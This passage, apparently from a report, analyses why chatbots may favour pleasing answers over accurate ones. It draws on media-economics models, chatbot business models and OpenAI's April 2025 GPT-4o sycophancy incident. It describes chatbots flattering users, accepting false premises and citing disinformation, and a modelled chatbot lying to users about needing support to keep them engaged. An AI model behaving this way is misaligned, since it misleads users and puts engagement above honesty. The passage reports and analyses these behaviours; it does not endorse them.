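They compared towns within the same small areas and adjusted for altitude, ruggedness, income and education, among other things. After these adjustments, towns with better reception had not voted differently in the five national elections from 1976 to 1992. The results were about the same in towns with fewer than 10,000 people, which Mediaset had little reason to target. These checks make the evidence of causation much stronger than the evidence from the soft news surveys.

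Early access to Mediaset increased support for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia. In 1994, when he first ran for office, a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength (a typical difference between towns) raised the party's vote share by 0.85 percentage points. Since almost everyone could watch by 1990, this is the effect of only a few extra years of access. Durante and colleagues estimate that without entertainment television in the 1980s, the party would have received about 1.5 points less. The effect lasted until the 2008 election. By 2013 it had disappeared, but towns with early access gave 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party.

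In surveys of individual voters, only two age groups showed a clear effect. The same increase in signal strength raised the probability of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 points among people who had been under 10 in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those who had been 55 or older. Children and older people also watched the most television.

### Whether Mediaset made children less able

Durante and colleagues think that children who grew up with Mediaset became less able and less interested in public life, which later made populist politicians more appealing to them. In a 2012 international test of adult skills, people who had been under 10 in 1985 scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy, and a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy, for each standard deviation increase in Mediaset's signal strength. They were also about 15 percentage points less likely to be interested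 in politics. People who were older in 1985 showed no significant loss on any of these measures.

A difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would be large, but the estimate is imprecise. The test sample had 4,598 people, only some of whom had been young children in 1985, and the literacy result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Records of about 1.36 million army conscripts give a more precise and much smaller estimate. On an intelligence scale from 1 to 7, where the average was 5.09, the same difference in signal strength lowered scores by 0.02 to 0.05 points. It mattered more at the bottom of the scale. About 2.4% of conscripts scored too low to serve, and better reception raised this share by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The conscripts had been 7 to 12 years old in 1985, so the effect could have been larger for younger children.

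If Mediaset did harm children's skills, it may have done so by taking time away from reading, studying and educational programmes. Earlier research suggests this, but the Italian data don't show what the children gave up. Television itself need not be harmful. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), whom Durante and colleagues cite, found that access to television in the United States in the 1950s slightly improved children's test scores.

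Angelucci and De Sio (2023) offer a different explanation in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*. They argue that entertainment programmes promote particular values, and that these values changed people's political views without making them less able. Using a 2006 survey, they found that early access to Mediaset had larger and more reliable effects on people's values than on their political attitudes.

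This is a serious alternative explanation for the votes but not for the lower test scores, though the scores could have fallen without affecting anyone's vote. The values are probably not traditionally conservative, because Durante and colleagues found that early viewers were no more opposed to abortion or same-sex marriage than other people. Fame is a less likely explanation, because more than 90% of Italians already knew who Berlusconi was in 1994, and early access to Mediaset did not affect that share.

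### Format, displacement and error

Entertainment can affect what people know in three ways. The first is a format effect, which comes from how a message presents its facts. For example, a joke can make a correct figure easier to remember or dismiss. The second is displacement, which happens when entertainment takes time that a person would have spent on something else. The third is error, where the content itself is false or misleading.

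Research on one of these provides little evidence about the others. Boukes and Hameleers gave both groups the same crime figures, so they could test the format of the correction but not whether satirists usually get their figures right. They also could not measure displacement, because they chose what people read.

Error can also follow displacement. Mediaset's entertainment contained hardly any political claims, and older Italians with early access to it showed no loss of interest in politics. But they became loyal to its channels, so when Mediaset introduced newscasts in 1991, they were about 17 percentage points more likely than other people their age to get their television news mainly from Mediaset. Those newscasts strongly favoured Berlusconi, which may be why this group voted for him.

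Entertainment can make errors more harmful even when it does not reduce learning. If people learn as much from satire as from plain news, a satirical programme that wrongly puts foreign aid at a quarter of the budget could mislead its viewers about as much as a news programme with the same error, unless they dismiss the figure as part of the joke. It could also reach people who would never have watched the news programme.

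## Why a market can reward pleasing answers over accurate ones

Economists have found two reasons a newspaper that gets things wrong can avoid losing readers to a more accurate one. Readers may enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed, or they may want only the truth but have no good way to tell which source provides it. Both ideas come from research on newspapers and television and apply to chatbots with some changes.

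### When readers enjoy agreement

In *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005), readers dislike slanted news, but they also dislike news that contradicts what they believe. Slant here means reporting true facts selectively. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are out of work and leaves out the earlier rate. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports a rise of just 0.2 points and leaves out the current rate.

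To put this into numbers, let d be what the data show, b what the reader believes and s the slant, so that the newspaper reports d + s. The reader's satisfaction is:

U = ū − χs² − φ(d + s − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of reading any news, and P is the price. χ (chi) measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ (phi) measures how much the reader dislikes contradiction. Slant and contradiction are squared, so a large amount of either bothers the reader far more than a small amount.

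The most satisfying slant is the one at which a little more or less makes no difference. To find it, take the derivative of U with respect to s and set it to zero:

−2χs − 2φ(d + s − b) = 0

s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ)

The newspaper therefore moves its report part of the way from the data towards the reader's belief. If the reader doesn't mind contradiction at all, φ is zero and so is the slant.

If a reader believes the answer is 10 when the truth is 0, with φ = 1 and χ = 3, the best slant is 10/4 = 2.5. An accurate report would reduce this reader's satisfaction by 100 units, all from contradiction. A report of 10 would reduce it by 300, all from slant, while a report of 2.5 would reduce it by only 75. Complete agreement is the worst of the three, so in this model a company that wants satisfied customers should slant its reports only part of the way toward what they believe.

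The best slant depends on χ. If the reader disliked slant no more than contradiction (χ = 1), it would double to 5. χ is probably low for many questions people ask chatbots, because someone who can't tell that an answer is slanted has little reason to be annoyed by it. For example, a chatbot could tell the user who believes that foreign aid takes a quarter of the budget how many billions the government spends on aid, which sounds enormous, and leave out the percentage.

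Competition does not remove the slant. When all readers share a belief, two rival newspapers slant exactly as much as a monopolist would, but charge less. When readers disagree, competition can increase the slant. A monopolist aims at the middle to keep everyone, while two rivals move apart because similar newspapers have to compete on price. With beliefs spread evenly from −10 to 10, a truth of 0 and the same φ and χ, the monopolist would not slant at all. The rivals would slant by 3.75 in opposite directions, more than even their most extreme readers would prefer.

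Mullainathan and Shleifer call someone who reads both newspapers a "conscientious reader". This reader still gets the whole story, because each newspaper prints the facts that the other omits. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that accuracy depends more on readers having different beliefs than on competition itself.

### When each user gets a separate answer

Unlike a newspaper, which prints one version of a story for all its readers, a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. Mullainathan and Shleifer did not consider this case, but their formula extends to it if b is the individual user's belief. With the numbers above, a user who believes 10 gets a slant of 2.5, a user who believes −10 gets −2.5, and a user who is already right gets no slant.

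The average size of the slant would be 1.25, compared with 0 for the single newspaper and 3.75 for the two rivals, so personalised answers are not necessarily the most distorted.

However, comparing sources would no longer help. Two chatbot companies competing for the same user are each writing for one person with one belief. This is the case in which all readers agree, where competition lowers the price but does not change the slant. If the user asked both chatbots, both answers would leave out the same facts. Users with opposite beliefs could compare their answers, but they seldom see each other's conversations.

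To please users by agreeing with them, a chatbot has to pick up what they believe, and the question often reveals it. ALIA's *Chatbots as a Source of Information?*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The test used a fabricated video claiming that up to 450 Ukrainians a month were dying while trying to cross the river Tisza to avoid military service. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether this was true, Anthropic's chatbot Claude rejected the claim. When NewsGuard asked in which river up to 450 Ukrainians die every month while trying to flee, Claude accepted the premise and cited pages from a Russian disinformation network to support it.

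The leading question apparently prompted Claude to search for supporting evidence instead of checking the claim. Nothing suggests that Anthropic profits from this error, but it shows that a small cue can lead a chatbot to give two users different answers about the same fact. Many chatbots also remember earlier conversations, which offer more clues about the user.

### When readers want only the truth

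Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, drop the assumption that readers enjoy agreement. The readers in their model want only the truth, but they can't observe how good a source is, so they judge it partly by what they already know. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper is careless. That inference is sensible, because poor sources contradict well-founded beliefs more often than good ones, but it gives companies a reason to avoid contradicting their customers.

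Suppose a user is 80% sure that foreign aid is a large part of the budget. The user doesn't know whether a chatbot is excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 90% of the time), and considers the two equally likely. From the user's point of view, an excellent chatbot has an 80% chance of agreeing. An ordinary one that answers honestly has a 74% chance: 72% that the user and the chatbot are both right, plus 2% that both are wrong. An ordinary chatbot is therefore slightly more likely to disagree. If the chatbot agrees, the user's estimate that it is excellent rises from 50% to 52%. If it disagrees, the estimate falls to 43%. The user is mistaken about foreign aid, so a correct answer lowers the user's opinion of the chatbot.

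A company with an ordinary chatbot can protect its reputation by making the chatbot agree with users as often as an excellent one would. In an example where nobody enjoys flattery, the company would do best to replace about 23% of the answers that contradict the user with answers that agree, if the truth never came out. The company and its users can still both end up worse off than if the company had to be honest, because the answers contain less information and people will pay less for them.

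The incentive to please weakens if users sometimes learn the truth later, because an answer that proves false shows them that the chatbot is ordinary. If users are likely enough to learn the truth, honesty becomes more profitable. In the foreign aid example, a chance of about 17% would be enough if the company had no prior opinion and its profits rose in proportion to its reputation. If the company started out sharing the user's belief, the chance would have to be about 30%. The figures depend on the assumptions, but they suggest that users don't have to check everything to keep a company honest.

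Gentzkow and Shapiro found some evidence for this. Local sports columnists do not excessively favour the home team when they predict results, though many of their readers might like them to, and weather reports show little bias. Competition can also help in this model, because a rival can expose a false report. Before the 2000 US presidential election, television news treated Bush and Gore more evenly in places with more competition between stations. This is only a correlation, and places with more stations may differ in other ways.

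The two models are hard to distinguish using what people say about the news. In one survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives believed all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. Conservatives may enjoy hearing their views confirmed, or they may think that a channel that agrees with them is more reliable. The difference matters for chatbots because proof that an answer was wrong would change the mind of a user who wants the truth, but might not drive away one who wants agreement.

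### Which answers events check

Chatbot users often find out quickly whether an answer was right, as when they ask whether it will rain tomorrow, how to get to the airport or how to fix a broken spreadsheet formula. Finding out whether advice on a tax return was right may take months. Medical advice is harder to judge, because many people recover whatever they do.

Gentzkow and Shapiro expect the most bias on subjects where the outcome is hard to observe or arrives years later, such as foreign wars, the effects of tax policies and the evidence on global warming. Many questions about public affairs are like this. A user who asks whether a tariff will help the economy will never see the same economy without the tariff. Even when a correct figure exists, people may never have to notice it. Someone can believe for a lifetime that foreign aid takes a quarter of the budget with no obvious consequence.

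Rivals are also less likely to expose a chatbot's errors than a newspaper's. Anyone can read a false article and rebut it, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer. The CNTI interviews suggested that users seldom check low-stakes answers they already agree with.

A chatbot's good record on practical questions can make this problem worse. Users who have received working code and correct directions may reasonably conclude that the chatbot is reliable and trust its answers about tariffs too. But the company might not lose any customers over a slanted answer about tariffs, even if it would lose them over bad code.

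### When deception keeps people talking

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) studies a more direct conflict between honesty and engagement. They model an emotional support chatbot whose developer wants users to keep talking. The chatbot can tell whether a user needs support, but the user is unsure and will continue only if the need seems likely enough.

In a simple example, 30 of a chatbot's 100 users need support. Each user will keep using the chatbot only if they think there is at least a 60% chance that they need support. With no information, each user puts the chance at 30% and leaves. If the chatbot always tells the truth, only the 30 who need support stay. But the developer can keep more users by having the chatbot also tell 20 of the other 70 that they need support. The chatbot then tells 50 users that they need support. They know it sometimes lies, but 30 of the 50 do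 need support, which is exactly 60%, so all 50 stay.

If p is the share of users who need support and x is the threshold, the chatbot lies to a fraction p(1 − x)/((1 − p)x) of the users who don't need support, and a share p/x of all users stay.

Pahuja and colleagues find that this deception does not lower users' expected payoff. In the example, a user gains 0.4 from staying when support is needed and 0.6 from leaving when it isn't. The table gives the totals for all 100 users.

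| What the chatbot does | Users who stay | Total payoff to users |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no information | 0 | 42 |
| Always tells the truth | 30 | 54 |
| Lies to 20 of the 70 who are fine | 50 | 42 |

The deceptive chatbot leaves users no better or worse off than a chatbot that tells them nothing, but 12 points worse off than an honest one. Pahuja and colleagues miss this loss because they treat constant honesty as equivalent to silence and assume that nobody would stay in either case. Under their own payoffs, however, users who need support would stay with an honest chatbot and benefit from it.

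The result also requires users to know how often the chatbot lies. If they believed it was always honest, it could tell all 100 that they needed support. All of them would stay, and their total payoff would fall to 12.

Scepticism protects users in this model. If they continued only when the chance of needing support was at least 75%, the chatbot could lie to only 10 of the 70. Users' own knowledge also helps. If their feelings were right 75% of the time and the chatbot had to convince even those who felt fine, it could lie to about 7.

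In this model, the chatbot lies by telling people who are doing fine that they are doing badly, so engagement pressure can lead to alarming answers as well as flattering ones. A chatbot that discusses the news might hold people's attention by exaggerating a threat, much as the soft news programmes that Baum studied favoured violence and scandal.

### How chatbots earn money

In these models, the company wants satisfied readers, a good reputation or long conversations. In practice, a chatbot company's goals depend on who pays it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, business products, usage-based fees from developers, and advertising.

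| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | Likely effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | People keep paying every month | Helps if subscribers notice errors, but pleasant answers may also keep them |
| Business customers | Employers renew and buy more | Mostly helps, because mistakes at work cost money |
| Usage fees | Customers send and receive more text | Depends on what the customer is building |
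| Advertising | More people see or click on advertisements | Rewards frequent use, whether or not the answers are right |

A subscription does not directly reward long conversations. The company pays for the computing power behind each answer, so it profits most from subscribers who pay every month and ask little. But people cancel products they have stopped using, so the company still wants them to come back. Usage fees can pass on engagement pressure from a customer's business, such as a companion app that makes its money from long conversations.

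Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Of its 1.2 billion weekly users, 100 million subscribe, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026). Yet *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers brought in more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the whole company's rate at about $50 billion. Advertising would therefore be about 2% of the total, though its share has probably grown since August.

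OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. They appear only on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month when it launched in the US. The more expensive plans and those for businesses and schools have none. Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of advertisements and made the point in a Super Bowl commercial, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads* (2026).

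OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for advertising. Advertisements must not influence answers and must be labeled and separate from them. They do not appear near topics such as health or politics, or in accounts that OpenAI believes belong to someone under 18. Advertisers cannot see conversations. The company also promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

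OpenAI uses conversations to choose advertisements, matching them to the current topic, past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Free users can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day. By October the system was interpreting what a user wanted over several messages and holding auctions among advertisers (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026).

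The rule that advertisements must not influence answers protects users from advertisers, but not from the kind of slant Mullainathan and Shleifer describe, which comes from what users themselves enjoy. OpenAI could follow the rule and still make its answers more agreeable so that people return and see more advertisements. Barring advertisements from political conversations weakens this incentive, since a flattering answer about foreign aid earns no advertising revenue by itself. But a user who likes that answer may come back the next day for a recipe and see an advertisement for a meal kit.

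The promise about time spent is more relevant to the problem, but a company can stop pursuing long conversations and still pursue frequent ones. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the promise is kept. In March OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. If Gentzkow and Shapiro are right, those measures are weak evidence of accuracy, because people also trust a source more when its claims match what they already believe.

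### What pushes companies towards accuracy

A reputation for getting things wrong can harm a company. Gentzkow and Shapiro recall that two top editors of the New York Times resigned in 2003 after one of its reporters was caught inventing material, and that CBS apologised in 2004 for a report on President Bush's military service that relied on doubtful documents. In both cases outsiders could examine what the news organisation had published. Chatbot companies face similar scrutiny when many users notice the same fault and post examples, as they did before OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, but a slant that varies from user to user is much harder to notice.

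Business customers are probably a stronger influence. An employer can test a chatbot on questions with known answers before buying it, and a law firm or a bank has good reason to drop one that makes things up. Since these customers now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, the company has a lot to gain from accuracy. Other users should also benefit somewhat, because a model that is better at finding and checking facts for a bank can do the same for a free user.

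But it may not affect the tone of the free product. Companies can adapt one model for different audiences. MacRumors reports that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of its GPT-6.2 Sol model made specifically for ChatGPT's Chat tab. An employer's tests would not reveal how that version responds to someone with a mistaken belief about foreign aid. OpenAI's financial priorities could encourage either accurate or pleasing answers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that a December memo made revenue the company's main measure of success, which favours business customers but also gives it a reason to earn more from people who don't pay.

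Lawsuits add another cost. In October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged users' delusions. Such cases give companies a reason to make chatbots less agreeable where agreement can lead to injury. They are unlikely to reduce ordinary political misinformation much, because a court would not recognise being given a wrong budget figure as a harm.

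European regulation could reach further, because no individual victim would have to come forward. ALIA raises the question of whether chatbots such as ChatGPT should count as "very large online search engines" under the EU's Digital Services Act. If they did, their providers would have to assess and reduce risks to society, including disinformation, and the European Commission could fine them for serious or repeated breaches. But regulators would have to test each question in several wordings, including ones that assume a false belief, because a chatbot that answers a neutral question correctly may still confirm the mistake in a leading one.

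## How product metrics shape a chatbot's style

A chatbot company can see whether a user clicked a thumbs-up and whether they came back the next day, but not whether the conversation left them better informed. Staff use figures such as ratings and return visits to decide which version of a model everyone gets, so users' tastes can shape the chatbot's style even if nobody sets out to make it flattering.

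### How an update reaches users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. During preference training, a set of reward signals scored the model's answers on whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. Engineers tested many small changes separately before combining them into one candidate.

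OpenAI then put the candidate model through several checks. Offline evaluations measured its performance on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and other subjects, and tested its personality. Experienced employees talked to it and reported their impressions, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

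The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model. Staff compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If a company assigns users at random, an A/B test is good evidence that the new version caused any difference in these figures, but it provides no evidence about effects that nobody measured.

### What each metric picks up

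| Metric | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether a user liked or disliked an answer enough to click | Users who don't click, and errors they don't notice |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer a user prefers at that moment | Whether either answer is true |
| Return rate | Whether people come back the next day, week or month | Why they come back |
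| Length of conversation | How long people talk to the chatbot | Whether they are interested, stuck or arguing |

All four metrics can reflect accuracy when users notice mistakes. Someone whose spreadsheet formula fails may click thumbs-down, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the user with the mistaken belief about foreign aid may click thumbs-up when the chatbot agrees. The correct answer might score better on conversation length, because the user might stay to argue with it.

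*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report in which people involved in training said that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day. OpenAI used the choices to train GPT-4o, an approach known internally as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. It also tracked a "win rate" from similar comparisons and watched its position on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

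### Why picking the best version is optimisation

A metric can shape a chatbot even if engineers never train on it. Suppose a company builds five candidates, scores each by how much users like it, and launches the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the score depends equally on how useful and how flattering a candidate is, and that the two traits are unrelated.

The best of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Because usefulness and flattery count equally toward the score, the winner is on average 1.16/√2, or about 0.8, standard deviations above the typical candidate on each. The company gets a chatbot that is both more useful and more flattering, although nobody asked for flattery. If it builds the next five candidates from the winner, and they vary as much as before, the flattery increases again.

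Earlier tests can make the problem worse. If engineers first discard the candidates that do badly on mathematics and coding, the finalists will probably be similar in usefulness but may still differ widely in tone. If usefulness varies only half as much as flattery among them, the winner will be about 1.0 standard deviation more flattering than the average finalist, and most of its advantage in the A/B test will come from flattery.

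Selection has limits, because a company can only choose among the versions it has built. Going from five candidates to ten would raise the flattery gain in the first example only from about 0.8 to 1.1. Training on users' approval can increase flattery much more, because it adjusts the model after each batch of scored answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used both methods in an update to GPT-4o that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

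The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, better memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a new training signal can change which answer scores highest, even if the old signal stays in place. Suppose the primary signal gives 8 points to a reply that corrects the user about foreign aid and 6 to one that agrees, while a signal based on clicks gives the correction 4 and the agreeable reply 9. If clicks count for 30% of the total, the correction gets 6.8 points and the agreeable reply gets 6.9, so training now favours agreement. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

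Clicks may not have been the only cause. OpenAI said memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted by Georgetown Law, said the update launched with a system message (written instructions the model receives before each conversation) that had unintended effects.

Before the launch, some expert testers said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Managers weighed these results against the testers' vague impression and launched the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

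OpenAI changed the system message late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert impressions, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

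These rules address the failure directly, because a tester's unease can now stop a popular update. But OpenAI still makes the decision, and it benefits when an update is popular. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification.

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under this rule, the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The rule had little effect in April because OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI also did not report how often the withdrawn version got facts wrong, so the incident is much better evidence that metrics can reward flattery than that they reduce factual accuracy.

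### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial because staff had previously judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. According to the investigation, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025.

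Employees also described how OpenAI chose the April update. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH clearly won the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's public account had mentioned "usage patterns" among its A/B metrics but had not said that the return rate favoured the sycophantic version.

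A member of Model Behavior, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, unless the discussion took place outside the formal review.

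After the launch, many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". These complaints could be consistent with the A/B test, even though they seem to contradict it. People who complain on social media may not be typical users, and praise that seems pleasant in one answer may become irritating after the tenth.

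The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, and said it was more balanced. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The New York Times reported that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

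### A less flattering model and pressure to grow

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users.

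These are large improvements, although OpenAI measured them itself. If the graders in the tests resembled those in training, GPT-5 could also have learned to satisfy the graders without improving as much in real conversations. The online result still shows that an A/B test can detect flattery if staff score the answers instead of looking only at what users do.

GPT-5 was also more accurate. On questions typical of ChatGPT use, the share of its factual claims that contained errors was 26% smaller than GPT-4o's. Many users still complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. For the users who complained, at least, greater accuracy did not make up for losing a tone they enjoyed.

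Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the New York Times that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Staff working towards such a goal have a reason to favour a tone that brings people back, and Turley had linked the problem to how users felt about the safer model. But the goal doesn't show that OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT more flattering, since a company can also gain users with a faster product or better search results.

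In a December 2025 memo, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT in response to competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that the memo called for "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. According to the full report, which Low reprints, the memo also called for OpenAI to be at the top of LM Arena. Virginia Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT* (2025) adds that the memo asked for better speed, reliability and personalisation.

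A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, which let it make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. The company also said it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. Those safeguards make a simple repeat of what happened in April less likely, but the December memo and the return of GPT-4o show that OpenAI still used users' preferences to guide ChatGPT's tone.

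Companies can also respond to complaints by offering personality settings. By November 2025, users could choose styles such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This lets people who want brisk answers avoid a chatty default. It could also let users choose the style most likely to agree with them, unless the company checks that every setting gives the same facts. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to some users until early 2026, when it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still used it every day, but that this could be about 100,000 people.

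Users' preferences also helped determine which model answered them. GPT-5 used a router to send each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned for longer. According to the system card, OpenAI continuously trained the router on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. If users disliked waiting, the preference data could push questions towards the fast model, while the correctness data could push difficult questions towards the slower one.

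### Whether returning shows usefulness

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI defends its attention to return rates. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It also tracks how regularly they come back, which it treats as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. It argues that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and that users who get real help will want to subscribe for longer. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

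For many tasks, return rates are probably a better measure of a chatbot's usefulness than conversation length. A person who gets a working formula in two minutes has more reason to return than someone who spends an hour correcting mistakes.

OpenAI's April update raised both users' ratings and their return rate. It also included other changes that could have brought people back, such as better memory, so flattery may not explain the whole increase. Still, the return rate gave OpenAI no sign that anything was wrong.

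People who worked on GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did much better than expected on LM Arena. One person described the effect of such training on daily users as a "'wow' bump". Users may have gained something the internal tests didn't measure, such as clearer emails, but the increase in popularity was not good evidence that the model knew more.

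Heavy use of a chatbot does not always mean that users benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

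OpenAI first responded to the April incident in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. By August, it said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment.

A longer measurement period should help with mistakes that users eventually discover, such as bad tax advice, but not with a wrong idea about foreign aid that nothing corrects. To catch those errors, a company would also need to check answers against the facts.

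The results so far favour measuring sycophancy directly. The daily return rate, which covers a longer period than a thumbs-up, rose with the sycophantic version, while scoring answers for sycophancy coincided with a large fall in sycophancy in GPT-5. The return rate is not a fair test of long-term satisfaction, since it can rise for reasons that people would later regret. A better test would randomly assign users to different versions, ask them months later whether the advice had been right, and compare their replies with the facts.

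### What companies say they want in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company bases its guidance on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of.

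In the new Model Spec text, OpenAI comes close to naming engagement pressure as a problem. It criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or after more thought. It also warns the model against deciding privately what someone "really" wants. For the foreign aid question, this would mean giving the correct figure and letting the user decide whether to support cuts.

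The revision also removed most of the detailed rules about style. Mowshowitz objects to the loss of guidance on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he considers more than matters of style. Training signals and user preferences could have more influence over tone now that there are fewer written rules about it. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model is still instructed not to tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

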